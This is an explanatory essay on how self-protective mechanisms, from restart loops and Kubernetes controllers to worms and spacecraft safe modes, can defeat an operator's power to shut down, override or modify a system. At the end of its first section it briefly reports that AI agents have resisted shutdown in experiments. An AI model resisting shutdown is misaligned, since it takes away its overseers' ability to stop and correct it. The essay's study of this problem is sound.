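# Self-protection in engineered systems and the operator's power to stop, override and change them

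## What self-protection means, and why a stop can look like a fault

Self-protection in an engineered system is any built-in feature that keeps the system running, intact or unaltered without anyone telling it to. A web server that restarts after a crash has it, and so does a phone that rejects software without the maker's signature. Engineers build such features because parts fail, attackers break in and people make mistakes, often when nobody is on hand to respond. The same features can get in the way of the operator, the person or organisation entitled to run, stop and change the system. For example, a program set to restart whenever it stops will also restart after its operator stops it on purpose.

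### IBM's programme for computers that manage themselves

Engineers had worked for decades on fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working correctly when some of its parts fail. In 2001 IBM proposed something broader. On 8 March Paul Horn, its head of research, told the US National Academy of Engineering that complexity had become the main obstacle to progress in computing, and a manifesto followed in October. Horn called the remedy autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Ganek and Corbi (2003) made the commercial case in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*. By the estimates they cited, companies were spending a third to a half of their computing budgets on preventing crashes or recovering from them, and operator error caused about 40% of outages. They attributed the errors to systems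 that had become too hard to understand for people who had seconds to decide, not to poor training.

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), a paper by two IBM researchers, describes four properties that an autonomic system should have. Self-configuration means the system sets up its own components from a high-level statement of what its owners want. Self-optimization means it keeps tuning its own settings, of which a large database may have hundreds, to improve speed or reduce cost. Self-healing means it detects a failed part and restarts, repairs or replaces it automatically. Self-protection, in IBM's sense, means it defends the whole system against attacks and against cascading failures that self-healing has not contained. This is narrower than self-protection in general, which includes self-healing, because a system that replaces its failed parts is keeping itself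 running.

Their worked example is an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output in three of them. The system goes back to the old version, works out from its logs which module is at fault, and sends a report to a developer. None of these steps needs a person. But the system has also reversed a change to its own software, and that would be a problem if the change had been an operator's urgent repair and the tests had been wrong.

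### The control loop and the missing heartbeat

A control loop underlies the four properties. Kephart and Chess pair each managed component, anything from a printer to a whole database, with a manager program that repeats four steps. The manager monitors the component through sensors, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge about the system at each step.

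Suppose a payment service sends its manager a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows it is running, every five seconds. A technician notices that the service is charging some customers twice, and she kills the process so that she can correct a settings file. The next heartbeat does not arrive. The monitoring step records the gap, and the analysis step classes the service as failed because a running service should signal every five seconds. The planning step looks up the remedy for a failed service, which is a restart, and the execution step starts the process again. The service resumes charging some customers twice before the technician has finished her edit.

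The loop worked as designed, using the only evidence it had. A missing heartbeat shows only that no signal arrived, which could result from a crash, a cut cable, an attack or an order to stop. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out the field's standard vocabulary, defines a shutdown as "an intentional halt of service by an authorized entity", whereas an outage is caused by a system failure. Intention and authority distinguish the two, and the loop cannot detect either from a missing heartbeat. Detecting intention alone would not be enough, because the same taxonomy counts people who halt a service without authority as intruders.

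Engineers have a good reason not to make the loop identify causes. A manager that restarts a failed component without diagnosing the failure can deal with failures that nobody foresaw. White, Hanson and colleagues (2004), in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, point out that a system able to replace a web server after a hardware crash can also recover when an attacker has crashed the server through a software bug. Similarly, Kephart and Chess say that a component that gets poor service from another may simply switch to a new supplier without diagnosing the problem. A loop that had to establish the cause before every restart would lose much of the speed that makes automatic restarts useful.

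How badly the technician fares depends partly on how much authority the loop has. Ganek and Corbi described five stages leading to full self-management. At the "predictive" stage, the software recommends an action and staff approve it. The next stage is "adaptive", where the software acts by itself. A predictive manager would have recommended restarting the service, and the technician would have turned it down.

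How easily a technician can stop a process also depends on the form of the manager's instructions. White and colleagues distinguish action policies, which pair a condition with a fixed response, from goal policies, which state a condition to attain and let the system decide how. "If the heartbeat stops, restart the process" is an action policy, and the technician can defeat it by moving the program file so that the restart fails. "Keep one payment service running" is a goal policy. A manager that plans for this goal may respond to the failed restart by starting a copy on another machine, which the technician then has to find and stop.

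Software in daily use resolves some of this ambiguity. On most Linux machines, a program called systemd starts the other services and supervises them. Its manual describes a watchdog feature in which systemd terminates a service if the gap between its "keep-alive pings" exceeds a limit set by the administrator. Under the restart setting that the manual recommends for long-running services, systemd then starts the service again, by default after a tenth of a second. Whether a deliberate stop lasts depends on how the technician gives it. If she uses systemd's own stop command, the service stays down. If she sends the process an ordinary termination signal directly and it dies of that signal, systemd counts a clean exit and leaves it down under the recommended setting, but restarts it under the setting "always". If she uses the forcible kill signal, which a hung process may require, systemd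 restarts the service under both settings. She intends the service to stay down in all three cases, but systemd has a record of her order only when she uses the stop command, because the signals go directly to the process.

A system has worse evidence about the state of a machine when it monitors that machine over a network. Kubernetes is open-source software that companies use to run programs on many machines at once. The Kubernetes documentation page *Node Status* says that each machine renews a small record every 10 seconds, and that a machine that has sent nothing for 50 seconds gets the status "Unknown". This label is accurate and differs from the one for a machine that reports itself unhealthy, but Kubernetes responds to both in much the same way. By default, it waits another five minutes and then begins to remove the silent machine's programs. If only the connection has broken, the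 order to remove them cannot arrive, and an older page of the Kubernetes documentation warns that they may keep running on the cut-off machine in the meantime. If a replacement starts elsewhere, an operator who wanted one copy of a program may briefly have two.

One remedy is to announce the stop through a channel other than the heartbeat. The design by White and colleagues includes a message for requesting a component's list of planned outages, so the components that rely on it can find out beforehand when it will be silent. This works for scheduled maintenance, but it helps little when a technician has just seen customers paying twice and needs to stop the component immediately.

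### Three powers of an operator

Killing the process was only one of the technician's options. An operator can have three powers over a system. Shutdown ends its operation. Override replaces the system's choice of action with the operator's while the system keeps running. Modification changes its code, settings, goals or, in a machine-learning system, its trained weights, the numbers it has learned from data. Correction is the use of any of these powers to fix a fault or a wrong behaviour. A system can allow one power and block another, so it makes little sense to call a system "controllable" without saying which power is meant.

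A driver can override a car's cruise control at once by touching the brake, but cannot modify the code that controls the speed.

Kubernetes can undo an operator's stop while still letting the operator change the system. Operators store a description of how the system should be, called the desired state, and automation keeps restoring the system to it. Part of that description is the number of copies of a program that should be running. Kubernetes replaces copies that are "deleted or terminated for any reason", in the words of its documentation, and terminates copies in excess of the stored number. Deleting a copy by hand therefore has no lasting effect, and an operator who wants fewer copies has to lower the stored number. An operator who knows this has lost no power, but one who doesn't may keep deleting copies that Kubernetes then replaces.

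IBM's architecture allows a component to accept shutdown but refuse override. White and colleagues give each component one interface through which an administrator can shut it down and another for changing its policies. The administrator's authority over those policies may be total or limited to matters such as monitoring and alerts. A component must reject any request that would break its policies or its agreements with other components, and whoever issues a directive "may expect, but not assume" that the component will carry it out. An administrator could therefore find that a component rejects a new job but still shuts down when ordered.

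The same architecture forbids outside programs to "reach inside" a component and manipulate it directly, because a component that others can alter at will cannot keep its agreements or defend itself. This reasoning is sound, but the rule creates a problem when the fault is in the code that checks incoming requests. Every order to repair that code has to pass through it, so the operator can get around it only by cutting the power.

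### Protection by stopping and protection by continuing

Many forms of self-protection cause no such trouble. A fuse contains a thin wire that melts when the current gets too high, breaking the circuit and saving the rest of the wiring. A thermal cut-out is a switch that opens when a motor overheats. Both protect by stopping. Avižienis and colleagues call a whole system fail-stop if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. Other mechanisms protect by keeping the system running or keeping it as it was. These include restarting, replication (running several copies so that the loss of one does no harm) and locks against changes to code or settings.

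Real systems mix the two. *Why Computer-Based Systems Should be Autonomic*, by Sterritt and Hinchey, describes both in Windows XP, which could download its own repairs but sometimes responded to trouble by switching to a "safe state" of limited operation. The paper also describes ANTS, a NASA concept for a swarm of 1,000 small spacecraft in the asteroid belt, 60 to 70% of which might be lost on arrival. In a solar storm, each craft would partly stop to protect itself, folding away the solar sail that charges its power sources. After a collision, another craft would take over the destroyed craft's tasks. If too few were left to do any science, the swarm would send mission control a request to launch more.

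Self-protection conflicts with shutdown mainly when a system protects itself by continuing to run. A blown fuse leaves a machine off, so an operator who wants it off loses nothing. A restart loop reverses any stop as if it were damage, including an operator's shutdown, much as a lock prevents any alteration as if it were damage, including an operator's repair. Protection by stopping can also frustrate operators. A cut-out may trip a pump in the middle of a flood, when the operator would rather sacrifice the motor. The operator loses the power to keep the pump running but keeps the power to stop it. Some designs use this asymmetry on purpose and let a system run only while it keeps receiving permission.

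Teaching the loop who the operator is would settle most cases if operators were always right, but designers of self-managing systems, aware of the 40% figure, did not assume they were. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, say self-protection includes protecting against users who delete an important file by mistake. They also describe a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2004, partly to develop software that would estimate how likely a system's own operator was to be malicious and prevent that operator from launching an attack. Kephart and Chess wanted systems to protect themselves from inconsistent, implausible or dangerous goals, although people supply those goals.

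Their reason was that a self-managing system greatly magnifies any error in the goals people give it. They also warned that such errors would be very difficult to trace and correct, which partly weakens the case for letting a system reject new goals. A check that rejects a dangerous new goal will sometimes reject a sound one, and then the old, mistaken goal stays in force. The harder it is to get goals right the first time, the more an operator needs to be able to change them later.

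Avižienis and colleagues name integrity and maintainability among the attributes of a dependable system. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, and maintainability is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs. These definitions are compatible because integrity excludes only improper alterations. But a running system needs some mechanism to tell proper alterations from improper ones, and orders from faults and attacks, and its signals may not contain enough information to do so. Can a system resist faults and attackers and still yield to its operators? In the cases so far, the resistance comes from a fixed mechanism, such as a restart loop, that has no aim of keeping itself running. Resistance can also come from a system's pursuit of a goal, which is one possible explanation for why AI agents have resisted shutdown in experiments. In that case, there may be no restart rule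 for an engineer to find and switch off.

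## Shutdown: programs that restart or copy themselves when stopped

A program becomes hard to shut down when a rule for replacing its lost parts runs in several places at once, even if the program has no goal and no information about its operator. Two researchers at Xerox found this out on a network of office computers in Palo Alto, California.

### A worm that replaced its missing segments

Xerox's Palo Alto research centre had over 100 Alto computers joined by a local network. An Alto could run only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home, which left the machines free overnight (Cox, 2008, *Worms and Distributed Computations*). *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that used these idle machines. Each program ran in pieces called segments, one per machine. Shoch and Hupp called the whole program a worm, after the "tapeworm"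 in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, a program that nobody can kill without demolishing the network.

Every segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy. If the worm had too few, a segment went through the network addresses in order and queried each machine to check whether it was free. Idle Altos ran a memory test at night, and the test program replied that the machine was free. The segment then requested that the idle machine restart and load its next program over the network. This was routine for an Alto, except that the program came from the segment. The machine received a copy of the worm and became another segment.

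To keep the worm complete, each segment regularly sent its status to all the others. With three segments that takes six messages a round, and with 100 it would take 9,900. Many of the worms had only three or four segments, which was enough to survive the loss of one machine. Each segment also kept a list of the others. When a machine had sent no messages for some time, the remaining segments treated it as failed, removed it from the list and assigned one segment to find a replacement. The status messages were heartbeats, but they could also stop because a user had taken the machine back.

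Users could reclaim a machine at any time by restarting it, which stopped the worm segment running there. The worm then started a segment on another machine, so being able to stop any one segment did not let anyone stop the whole worm. The simplest worm existed only to test this mechanism. Users reclaimed machines too rarely to test it properly, so Shoch and Hupp gave each segment a timer that ended it after a random interval. Segments then ended far more often, and the worm kept replacing them.

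One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found dozens of machines dead. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the machine ran it briefly, answered a query from the worm and received the worm program, which promptly crashed. The worm was still short of a segment, so it kept looking for another machine. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. If so, the rule for replacing missing segments was working as written, but each attempt crashed another machine and left the worm still incomplete.

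Nobody could tell which machines still held live segments, some machines were in locked rooms, and the Alto's design did not allow anyone to take control of it over the network. But Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about something like this and had built an emergency stop into the worm. From a separate control program, they sent a special packet that stopped every running segment, whatever else it was doing. People had to restart the 100 crashed machines around the building by hand, because a crashed Alto was running nothing that could receive the packet.

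The stop packet was a better method than an earlier one that Shoch and Hupp mention, because it worked without anyone knowing where the segments were. In the early 1970s a program called Creeper moved around the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet, and one version sometimes copied itself. A second program, called Reaper, had to move around the network, find each copy and log it out.

A worm could also grow without any corrupted copy. For example, a worm might have two segments, one at each end of a cable, with a repeater (a device that passes signals between two lengths of cable) in the middle. If someone unplugs the repeater, each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as stopped and starts a replacement on its own side. There are now two complete worms, and when the repeater is reconnected, four machines are running a program meant for two. If a network breaks into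 *k* parts with at least one segment in each, a worm of *n* segments can grow to *k* × *n*. A link that carries messages in only one direction causes similar trouble, because one segment detects a complete worm while the other tries to start a replacement.

Changing how long a segment waited before presuming another dead could not fix this. With a short wait, a single lost packet could trigger a needless replacement. Worms that waited longer ran with too few segments, and some died out because they did not replace their losses in time. Shoch and Hupp got better results by having segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that kept having trouble receiving reports from the others treated itself as faulty and shut itself down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink a worm or shut it down if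 it grew past set limits. After the test period, the worms ran without fault until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

### A worm built to ignore the answer

Shoch and Hupp's worms used only machines that reported themselves idle, and they stopped when ordered to. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that instead broke into computers on the Internet. It exploited flaws in their mail and user-information programs, exploited trust between machines and guessed passwords. A report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO (1989), estimated that it infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 machines on the Internet.

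According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against conviction, Morris wanted only one copy of the worm on each machine, because several would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. He therefore had the worm check whether a machine already held a copy. Administrators could easily have blocked the worm by programming their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so Morris had it copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes".

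The program's code has a slightly different mechanism with the same ratio. Seeley describes it in *A Tour of the Worm*, working from a reconstruction of the source code. A new copy tried to contact any other copy on the same machine through a fixed network port. If it succeeded, the two exchanged random numbers to settle which should quit. But a test at the start of this routine made one copy in seven skip it. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, found the same ratio and called these copies "immortal". They never looked for another copy, so neither a real one nor a decoy set up by an administrator could make them quit.

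On average, one in seven copies that arrived on a machine would never give way to another. The effect depended on how many arrived, which Morris had greatly underestimated. Spafford's chronology records that one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempted infections from Cornell between midnight and 7.30 a.m. If each attempt had started a copy, about 32 of them would never have given way. Morris had counted on routine restarts to clear copies away, but machines were typically restarted only every week or two.

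Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, but other flaws contributed. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, show that if several copies started within a few seconds of each other, most of them could permanently stop taking part in the contest. On a slow machine the exchange of numbers could time out, with the same result, so the limit on copies was least reliable on machines that already had too many. A copy that lost the contest set a variable named "pleasequit" but went through a round of password guessing before it quit. Seeley adds that new copies inherited no record of which machines were already infected, so they attacked the machine they had come from. Even without the immortal copies, many machines would probably have slowed badly.

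The worm reached the main computer of Seeley's department at the University of Utah at 8.49 p.m. Pacific time. The computer's load, the average number of jobs queued to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. By 10.06 p.m. the computer had reached its maximum of 100 active processes and was unusable. Jeff Forys, one of the staff, killed the worms at 10.20, but by 10.41 new infections had pushed the load to 27, and he shut the computer down. At 11.21, with the machine running again, the load reached 37 although Forys was killing worms continuously.

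Forys had full control of that computer but none over the infected machines elsewhere that kept sending new copies. The measures that worked prevented copying. The worm had to compile part of itself on each new machine, so renaming the compiler stopped it. So did creating a directory named "sh" where the worm needed to write a file of that name. Once reinfection was blocked, killing the existing copies had a lasting effect. Eichin and Rochlis also list an attempt to stop the worm with its own "pleasequit" variable, but this did almost nothing.

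Morris had no stop packet to send, so he and a friend at Harvard posted an anonymous message telling administrators how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. Eichin and Rochlis found that the message sat for 20 hours at a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis, then took another six hours to reach their machines at MIT. Many sites had reacted to the attack by turning off their mail. Eichin and Rochlis regard this as a serious mistake, because it often blocked the only route for the removal instructions and the worm could still get in by other means. Most sites were clear of the worm after two days, according to GAO.

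Given his aim, Morris's fear of false replies was reasonable. An opponent can try to forge any signal that stops a program, and the administrators of the computers his worm broke into were his opponents. Shoch and Hupp had much less reason to worry about forgery, because they worked inside one building with users who knew about the experiment. But Morris's remedy did not distinguish false "yes" replies from true ones. It disregarded a seventh of all "yes" replies, and practically all of those on the first night must have been true, because nobody had yet worked out how the check operated.

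### How present-day software marks a stop as intended

Modern restart software also has to determine whether to restart a program that has ended. It has better information than the Xerox segments had, because it usually runs on the same machine as the program or keeps its own record of what the operator asked for.

On Linux, systemd does not restart a service that was stopped with systemd's own stop command. Otherwise, whether it restarts the service depends on how the process ended. According to the systemd manual, an administrator can also list exit codes (the numbers programs return when they end) that prevent a restart. If the payment service in the earlier example returned one of these codes whenever it detected that its settings were being repaired, systemd would leave it down even under the setting "always".

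To stop a service, systemd runs any stop commands that the administrator has configured for it, then sends it a termination signal. If the service is still running when a time limit expires, systemd sends the kill signal, which a process cannot ignore. A service can delay the kill signal by repeatedly sending systemd a message that extends the limit. This is useful for a database that needs another minute to write its data to disk. But a faulty service could keep sending the message indefinitely, and the technician would then have to send the kill signal herself.

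In Erlang, a programming language developed for telephone systems, programmers decide in advance whether a process should restart after it ends. Erlang programs consist of many small processes, and a process called a supervisor watches over a group of them. *Supervisor Behaviour*, a chapter of Erlang's documentation, describes the basic idea as keeping child processes alive by restarting them when necessary. The programmer labels each child permanent, temporary or transient. According to erldocs, a copy of the Erlang reference manual, the supervisor always restarts a permanent process, never restarts a temporary one, and restarts a transient one only if it ends abnormally, meaning for a reason other than "normal" or "shutdown".

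In a payment system, a process that handles a single card payment could be transient. It would restart if it crashed halfway, but not if it ended normally after the payment went through. The process that listens for new payments could be permanent. It would restart even after a normal exit, so an operator who wanted it to stay down would have to stop it through the supervisor. Elixir, a language built on Erlang, uses the same scheme. Its manual page, *Supervisor behaviour*, describes the label as controlling which endings count as successful, and for a temporary process even a crash does.

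Erlang also limits restarts. If a supervisor exceeds a set number of restarts within a set period, it ends all its child processes and then itself. The default limit is one restart in five seconds, so a second crash within five seconds of the first can shut down the whole group. According to the Erlang documentation, this prevents a process from repeatedly dying and restarting for the same reason. The runaway worm at Xerox had no such limit and kept recruiting machines after dozens of failures. If each segment had stopped after three failed replacements, far fewer machines would probably have crashed.

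Under this limit, a short burst of crashes in one process also shuts down healthy ones. The limit is also not a dependable way to stop a program. The supervisor may have a higher supervisor, which may start the whole group again. And an operator who kills a process once a minute will never exceed a limit of one restart in five seconds.

Kubernetes compares the number of running copies of a program with the number in the desired state, regardless of why a copy stopped. The tutorial *Understanding the operation of the ReplicaSet controller* demonstrates this with three copies. After the reader deletes one, the list again contains three, two of them 34 minutes old and one 47 seconds old. If the reader deletes all three, Kubernetes starts three new ones.

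The same comparison also removes surplus copies. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a user creates extra copies by hand, and the controller takes charge of them because they carry the matching label, then immediately terminates them. If the stored number is zero, the controller therefore keeps the program off by terminating any matching copy that a user starts, just as it replaces a deleted copy when the number is three.

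The operator still has to change the right count. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* page says that users normally define a higher-level object, a Deployment, and let it manage the copies. If an operator sets the count to zero only at the lower level, the Deployment restores it. An administrator who wants to examine a misbehaving copy can also change its label, which makes Kubernetes stop managing that copy and start a replacement. Setting the count to zero afterwards removes the replacement but leaves the original running.

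### The arithmetic of stopping copies

Suppose a program runs as three copies on three machines, and the copies monitor one another as the Xerox segments did. When one stops, the others detect it and have a replacement running 20 seconds later. An operator tries to stop the program by killing one copy every minute.

When the operator kills the first copy, the number of copies falls from three to two. Twenty seconds later it is three again, and it stays there for 40 seconds until the next kill. The operator has killed 60 copies after an hour and 1,440 after a day, but the program has never had fewer than two. It has lost about 11% of its capacity, because one of three copies is missing for a third of the time.

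A replacement starts 20 seconds after a copy is killed, so to end the program the operator has to kill all three copies before the first replacement starts. If the kills are evenly spaced, the two gaps between them must each be shorter than 10 seconds.

| Time between kills | Fewest copies running | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2 | The program continues |
| 15 seconds | 1 | The program continues |
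| 9 seconds | 0 | The program ends after 18 seconds |

With *n* copies and a repair time of *R* seconds, the gap between kills has to be shorter than *R* ÷ (*n* − 1). For ten copies and the same 20 seconds, that is about 2.2 seconds. Engineers add copies and speed up repair to make a service more reliable, and both changes make it harder to stop the service this way. The calculation also understates the difficulty, because in practice the operator has to find each replacement before killing it.

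Even nine-second kills work only because the repair rule is inside the copies and disappears with the last of them. In Kubernetes, the rule runs in a separate controller that starts three more copies when none are left, so the operator can't stop the program by killing copies, however quickly. The operator has to set the stored number of copies to zero. Speed then no longer matters, because the controller removes the three copies itself and would remove a fourth if one appeared.

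A single order to stop, even one sent to every copy at once, is less reliable than a stored target of zero copies. If the Xerox stop packet had reached only two segments of a three-segment worm, the third would have rebuilt the worm as usual, and the operators would have had to notice and send the packet again. The worm watcher came closer to a lasting shutdown because it kept comparing the worm's size with a limit and could act as often as necessary. For a shutdown to last, the repair machinery itself has to keep the program off, just as it otherwise keeps it running.

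The stop order also needs a path that does not depend on the program working properly. Shoch and Hupp's stop packet came from an independent control program and made worm segments stop regardless of what they were doing. Morris's instructions for stopping his worm had to travel through a network the worm had clogged. systemd can forcibly end a service that ignores the first request to stop, but it lets the service postpone this. An Erlang supervisor can kill a child process at once, give it a fixed time to stop, or wait indefinitely. The Elixir manual advises against waiting indefinitely for ordinary processes, because one that never stops keeps the whole application from stopping.

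Setting the desired number of copies to zero in Kubernetes does not stop a copy whose machine has lost its connection to the controller. The operator has to reach that machine another way or wait for the connection to return.

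## Commandability: how spacecraft protect themselves and keep listening

If a Kubernetes machine loses its connection, someone can usually walk over and unplug it, but a spacecraft's operators can reach it only by radio. They can stop, override or modify the craft only while it has commandability, the ability to receive and carry out their commands. Its self-protection therefore has to preserve both the hardware and commandability until the operators can intervene.

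### Why help comes too late

On 18 November 2026, Voyager 1, launched in 1977, became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth. At that distance, a command from its engineers takes about 24 hours to arrive, and the response takes another 24 (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*).

A month earlier, NASA's antennas had failed to detect the craft's signal in two sessions a day apart. The signal came back on 20 October, before the team had sent any command in response. According to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on, a swap the onboard computers make automatically. The engineers did not yet know what had caused the loss of contact.

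Even an hour's delay can be too long. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives the example of Cassini, which orbited Saturn and whose signals took well over an hour to reach Earth. If a valve had failed to close after a routine increase in tank pressure, the tank could have burst while ground controllers were still reading normal pressures, so only equipment on board could act in time.

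### The safe, commandable state

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, set out its rules for automatic fault protection in a short engineering guide, *Fault Protection* (1995). Under these rules, the main purpose of fault protection outside critical events is to put the craft in a "safe, commandable state" and keep it there, typically for two weeks. That gives people on the ground time to notice the problem at the next scheduled contact, investigate it and send a remedy.

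Engineers call this condition safe mode. The craft cancels its current sequence, a stored list of timed commands, and switches off instruments and other nonessential equipment. It turns to an angle that keeps its temperatures safe and changes to a low-gain antenna, which works without precise pointing. Safe mode is a regular part of operations. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) used a database of 240 entries into safe mode by 21 spacecraft.

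Safe mode suspends a spacecraft's work but keeps its radio receiver on so that operators can still reach it. The spacecraft can miss important observations as a result. SatNews (2025) reported that NASA's Juno entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, during its 71st close approach to Jupiter. Its instruments shut down as designed and stayed off for the rest of the flyby.

When the aims of safe mode conflict, JPL's guide puts safe hardware first, then the uplink (the radio path from Earth), then the downlink (the path back). Hardware comes first because a dead craft cannot receive anything. The uplink comes before the downlink because operators may still be able to repair a craft that cannot report, but only if it can receive commands. Working without reports is slow, though. In November 2026 Voyager 1 began sending a radio signal that carried no data. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right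 as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that after a similar fault in November 2023, engineers needed until June 2024 to restore normal science operations.

Several other rules limit what the craft may do on its own. It handles a fault only if ground control cannot practically do so, or if the fault needs action within two weeks. Ground control always diagnoses the fault and returns the craft to normal operations. Where applicable, ground control can enable or disable each automatic response, and can change the thresholds that trigger it without rewriting the software. An operator who knows that a temperature sensor has broken can therefore turn off the response that depends on it.

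After a response has cancelled a non-critical sequence, the craft must not resume that sequence automatically. The guide gives no reason, but the sequence may have caused the fault, for example by switching on more equipment than the power supply could support. Waiting also gives operators time to decide whether it is safe to resume. After repeated reboots of its Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, JPL kept the craft in safe mode for several more weeks, although its power, temperatures and communications were healthy, because analysts had found an unlikely pattern of two computer resets, minutes apart, that could endanger it. If the orbiter had resumed work automatically once its readings looked normal, JPL would not have had that choice.

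The craft also records engineering data before, during and after a fault response. The response must not overwrite the diagnostic record, or a restart could clear the fault's symptoms and also erase the data needed to explain it. Operators should be able to reconstruct which monitor tripped, when, and what the craft did next.

JPL does not require automatic protection against operator errors because it wants to keep the design simple. Operators do make errors, and Morgan's example is a command that accidentally turns off the craft's own receiver. A response that covers this and many other cases uses an onboard timer, which counts down from a preset value, usually several days, and resets with every command from Earth. If the timer reaches zero, the craft acts as if it can no longer receive. Cassini's response was to enter safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command. If none came, it swapped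 radio parts in stages, with pauses of five to seven hours for the ground to try again, and finally switched to the other main computer.

Like the heartbeat monitor on the payment service, this command-loss response treats silence as a failure, and it can be just as wrong, since the broken antenna may be on Earth. But when the heartbeat monitor is wrong, it undoes what the operator did, while a mistaken command-loss response searches for a way to reach the operator. Morgan says that JPL's other fault responses eventually disable themselves so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. The command-loss response repeats until a single command from Earth ends it.

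NASA is now working towards more autonomous spacecraft. Its *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) describes the ability to detect and compensate for faults without human intervention as a requirement for fully autonomous missions. Such missions would shift the balance set by the 1995 guide, which made ground control the default and automation the exception.

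### When the event comes first

During a critical event the priorities change, and JPL's guide puts completing the event above both the safety of the craft and commandability. To enter orbit around a planet, for example, a craft has to fire its engine at the right moment and for long enough that the planet's gravity can capture it. A craft that went into safe mode halfway through might fly past the planet undamaged. If a fault response interrupts a critical sequence, the sequence continues by itself once the response has finished. Engineers may also disable some monitors beforehand so that a false alarm cannot disrupt the event.

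Waiting for orders is a good policy only when waiting does little harm, which is why this exception exists. During the event, however, operators give up the power to correct the craft. At Saturn they lose little, because an order to stop could not arrive in time anyway. The same exception would be much harder to defend in a machine whose operators are standing beside it. It stays narrow because people decide in advance which events are critical, and normal priorities return when the event is over. But if the critical sequence itself contains a mistake, the craft will continue to carry it out.

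The European-Japanese craft BepiColombo came close to the outcome that the exception is meant to prevent. On 21 November 2026 it fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* that a software fault ended the planned 37-minute burn after about 77% of the intended change in velocity. When contact resumed, controllers found the craft in safe mode. Mercury had still captured it, but a mission with less margin could have failed to reach orbit, even with the spacecraft safe and commandable.

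### The rover that would not switch off

JPL landed the rover Spirit on Mars in January 2004. Less than three weeks later, its operators lost the ability to shut it down. Reeves, who led the flight software team, and Neilson, who led the work on fault protection, describe what happened in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

On 21 January, Spirit's 18th Martian day, the signal dropped out at about 9.16 a.m. local time, 14 minutes early. The team blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. Early that afternoon they ordered a "beep", a short signal without data, and it arrived on time, which showed that the rover could still carry out commands. But the session scheduled for 2 p.m. produced nothing. Early the next day an orbiter passing overhead picked up two minutes and 20 seconds of filler code. Later that day the team got a beep only by sending the command at the very low data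 rate that fault protection selects after a major fault.

On day 20 Spirit finally sent usable data, which showed that its computer had restarted many times. The rover's software was designed to reset the computer after any severe error. If the error occurred during startup, the software delayed the reset to give operators on the ground time to intervene. The delays followed a repeating pattern of 15 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour. The software had no limit on the number of restarts, unlike an Erlang supervisor, which stops after too many.

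Even with the delays, a half-hour radio session that began at a random moment had only about one chance in three of finishing. To finish, it had to start in the first 30 minutes of the hour-long gap in each 90-minute cycle. Resets cut off several sessions, and some commands arrived incomplete because a reset happened during transmission.

The data also showed that the rover was warmer than expected and its batteries were lower, so it had probably stayed on all night when it should have switched itself off to save power. The team ordered a shutdown, and the signal stopped at the predicted time. Fifty minutes later they ordered a beep, which the rover could not send if it was off, and the beep arrived.

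They then tried to cancel the radio sessions scheduled for the night, but Earth had set below the Martian horizon and the commands did not get through. The team could still reach the orbiters, so it had them turn off the beacons that would have prompted Spirit to transmit.

During the night the batteries ran low, and the software's low-power response also failed to shut the rover down. Some time between 4.28 and 6.15 a.m., a protective circuit on the battery charger board disconnected the batteries, and the electronics at last lost power. The circuit, which keeps the batteries from draining completely, worked without the flight software.

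From 8.30 the team repeatedly sent a command to put the rover into what they called "crippled mode", and at 8.57 sunlight switched the rover on again. Hardware processed the command without the flight software, by setting a few bits in a register. The software checked those bits whenever it started, and if they were set, it did not use the file system in flash memory, where the rover stored its data. The team suspected this file system because the rover had sent no recorded data since the trouble began.

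At 11 a.m. a signal arrived, and eight minutes later the team ordered a reset. They now had a way to prevent the continuous restarts. At 12.20 p.m. they ordered the rover to shut down for 24 hours. They then ordered it to send two beeps and received neither, which suggested that the shutdown had worked.

### Why the shutdown failed

Spirit's commercial file system kept using working memory for deleted files. One wrong setting let it take all of the computer's free memory, and another suspended any task that requested memory when none was left, without giving an error message. A health monitor reset the computer whenever it found a suspended task. At each start, the software rebuilt its record of the file system, which filled the memory again and led to another suspended task. The boot software alternated between stored copies of the flight software, but this could not help because the problem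 was in the files.

The suspended task also held a lock that prevented corruption by letting only one task at a time change the file system. The shutdown routine needed the same lock to stop storage activity before cutting the power. It had no time limit, so it kept waiting for a task that would never run again. The lock, the monitor that caught stuck tasks and the orderly shutdown were each reasonable, but together they kept the rover on until its batteries were nearly empty.

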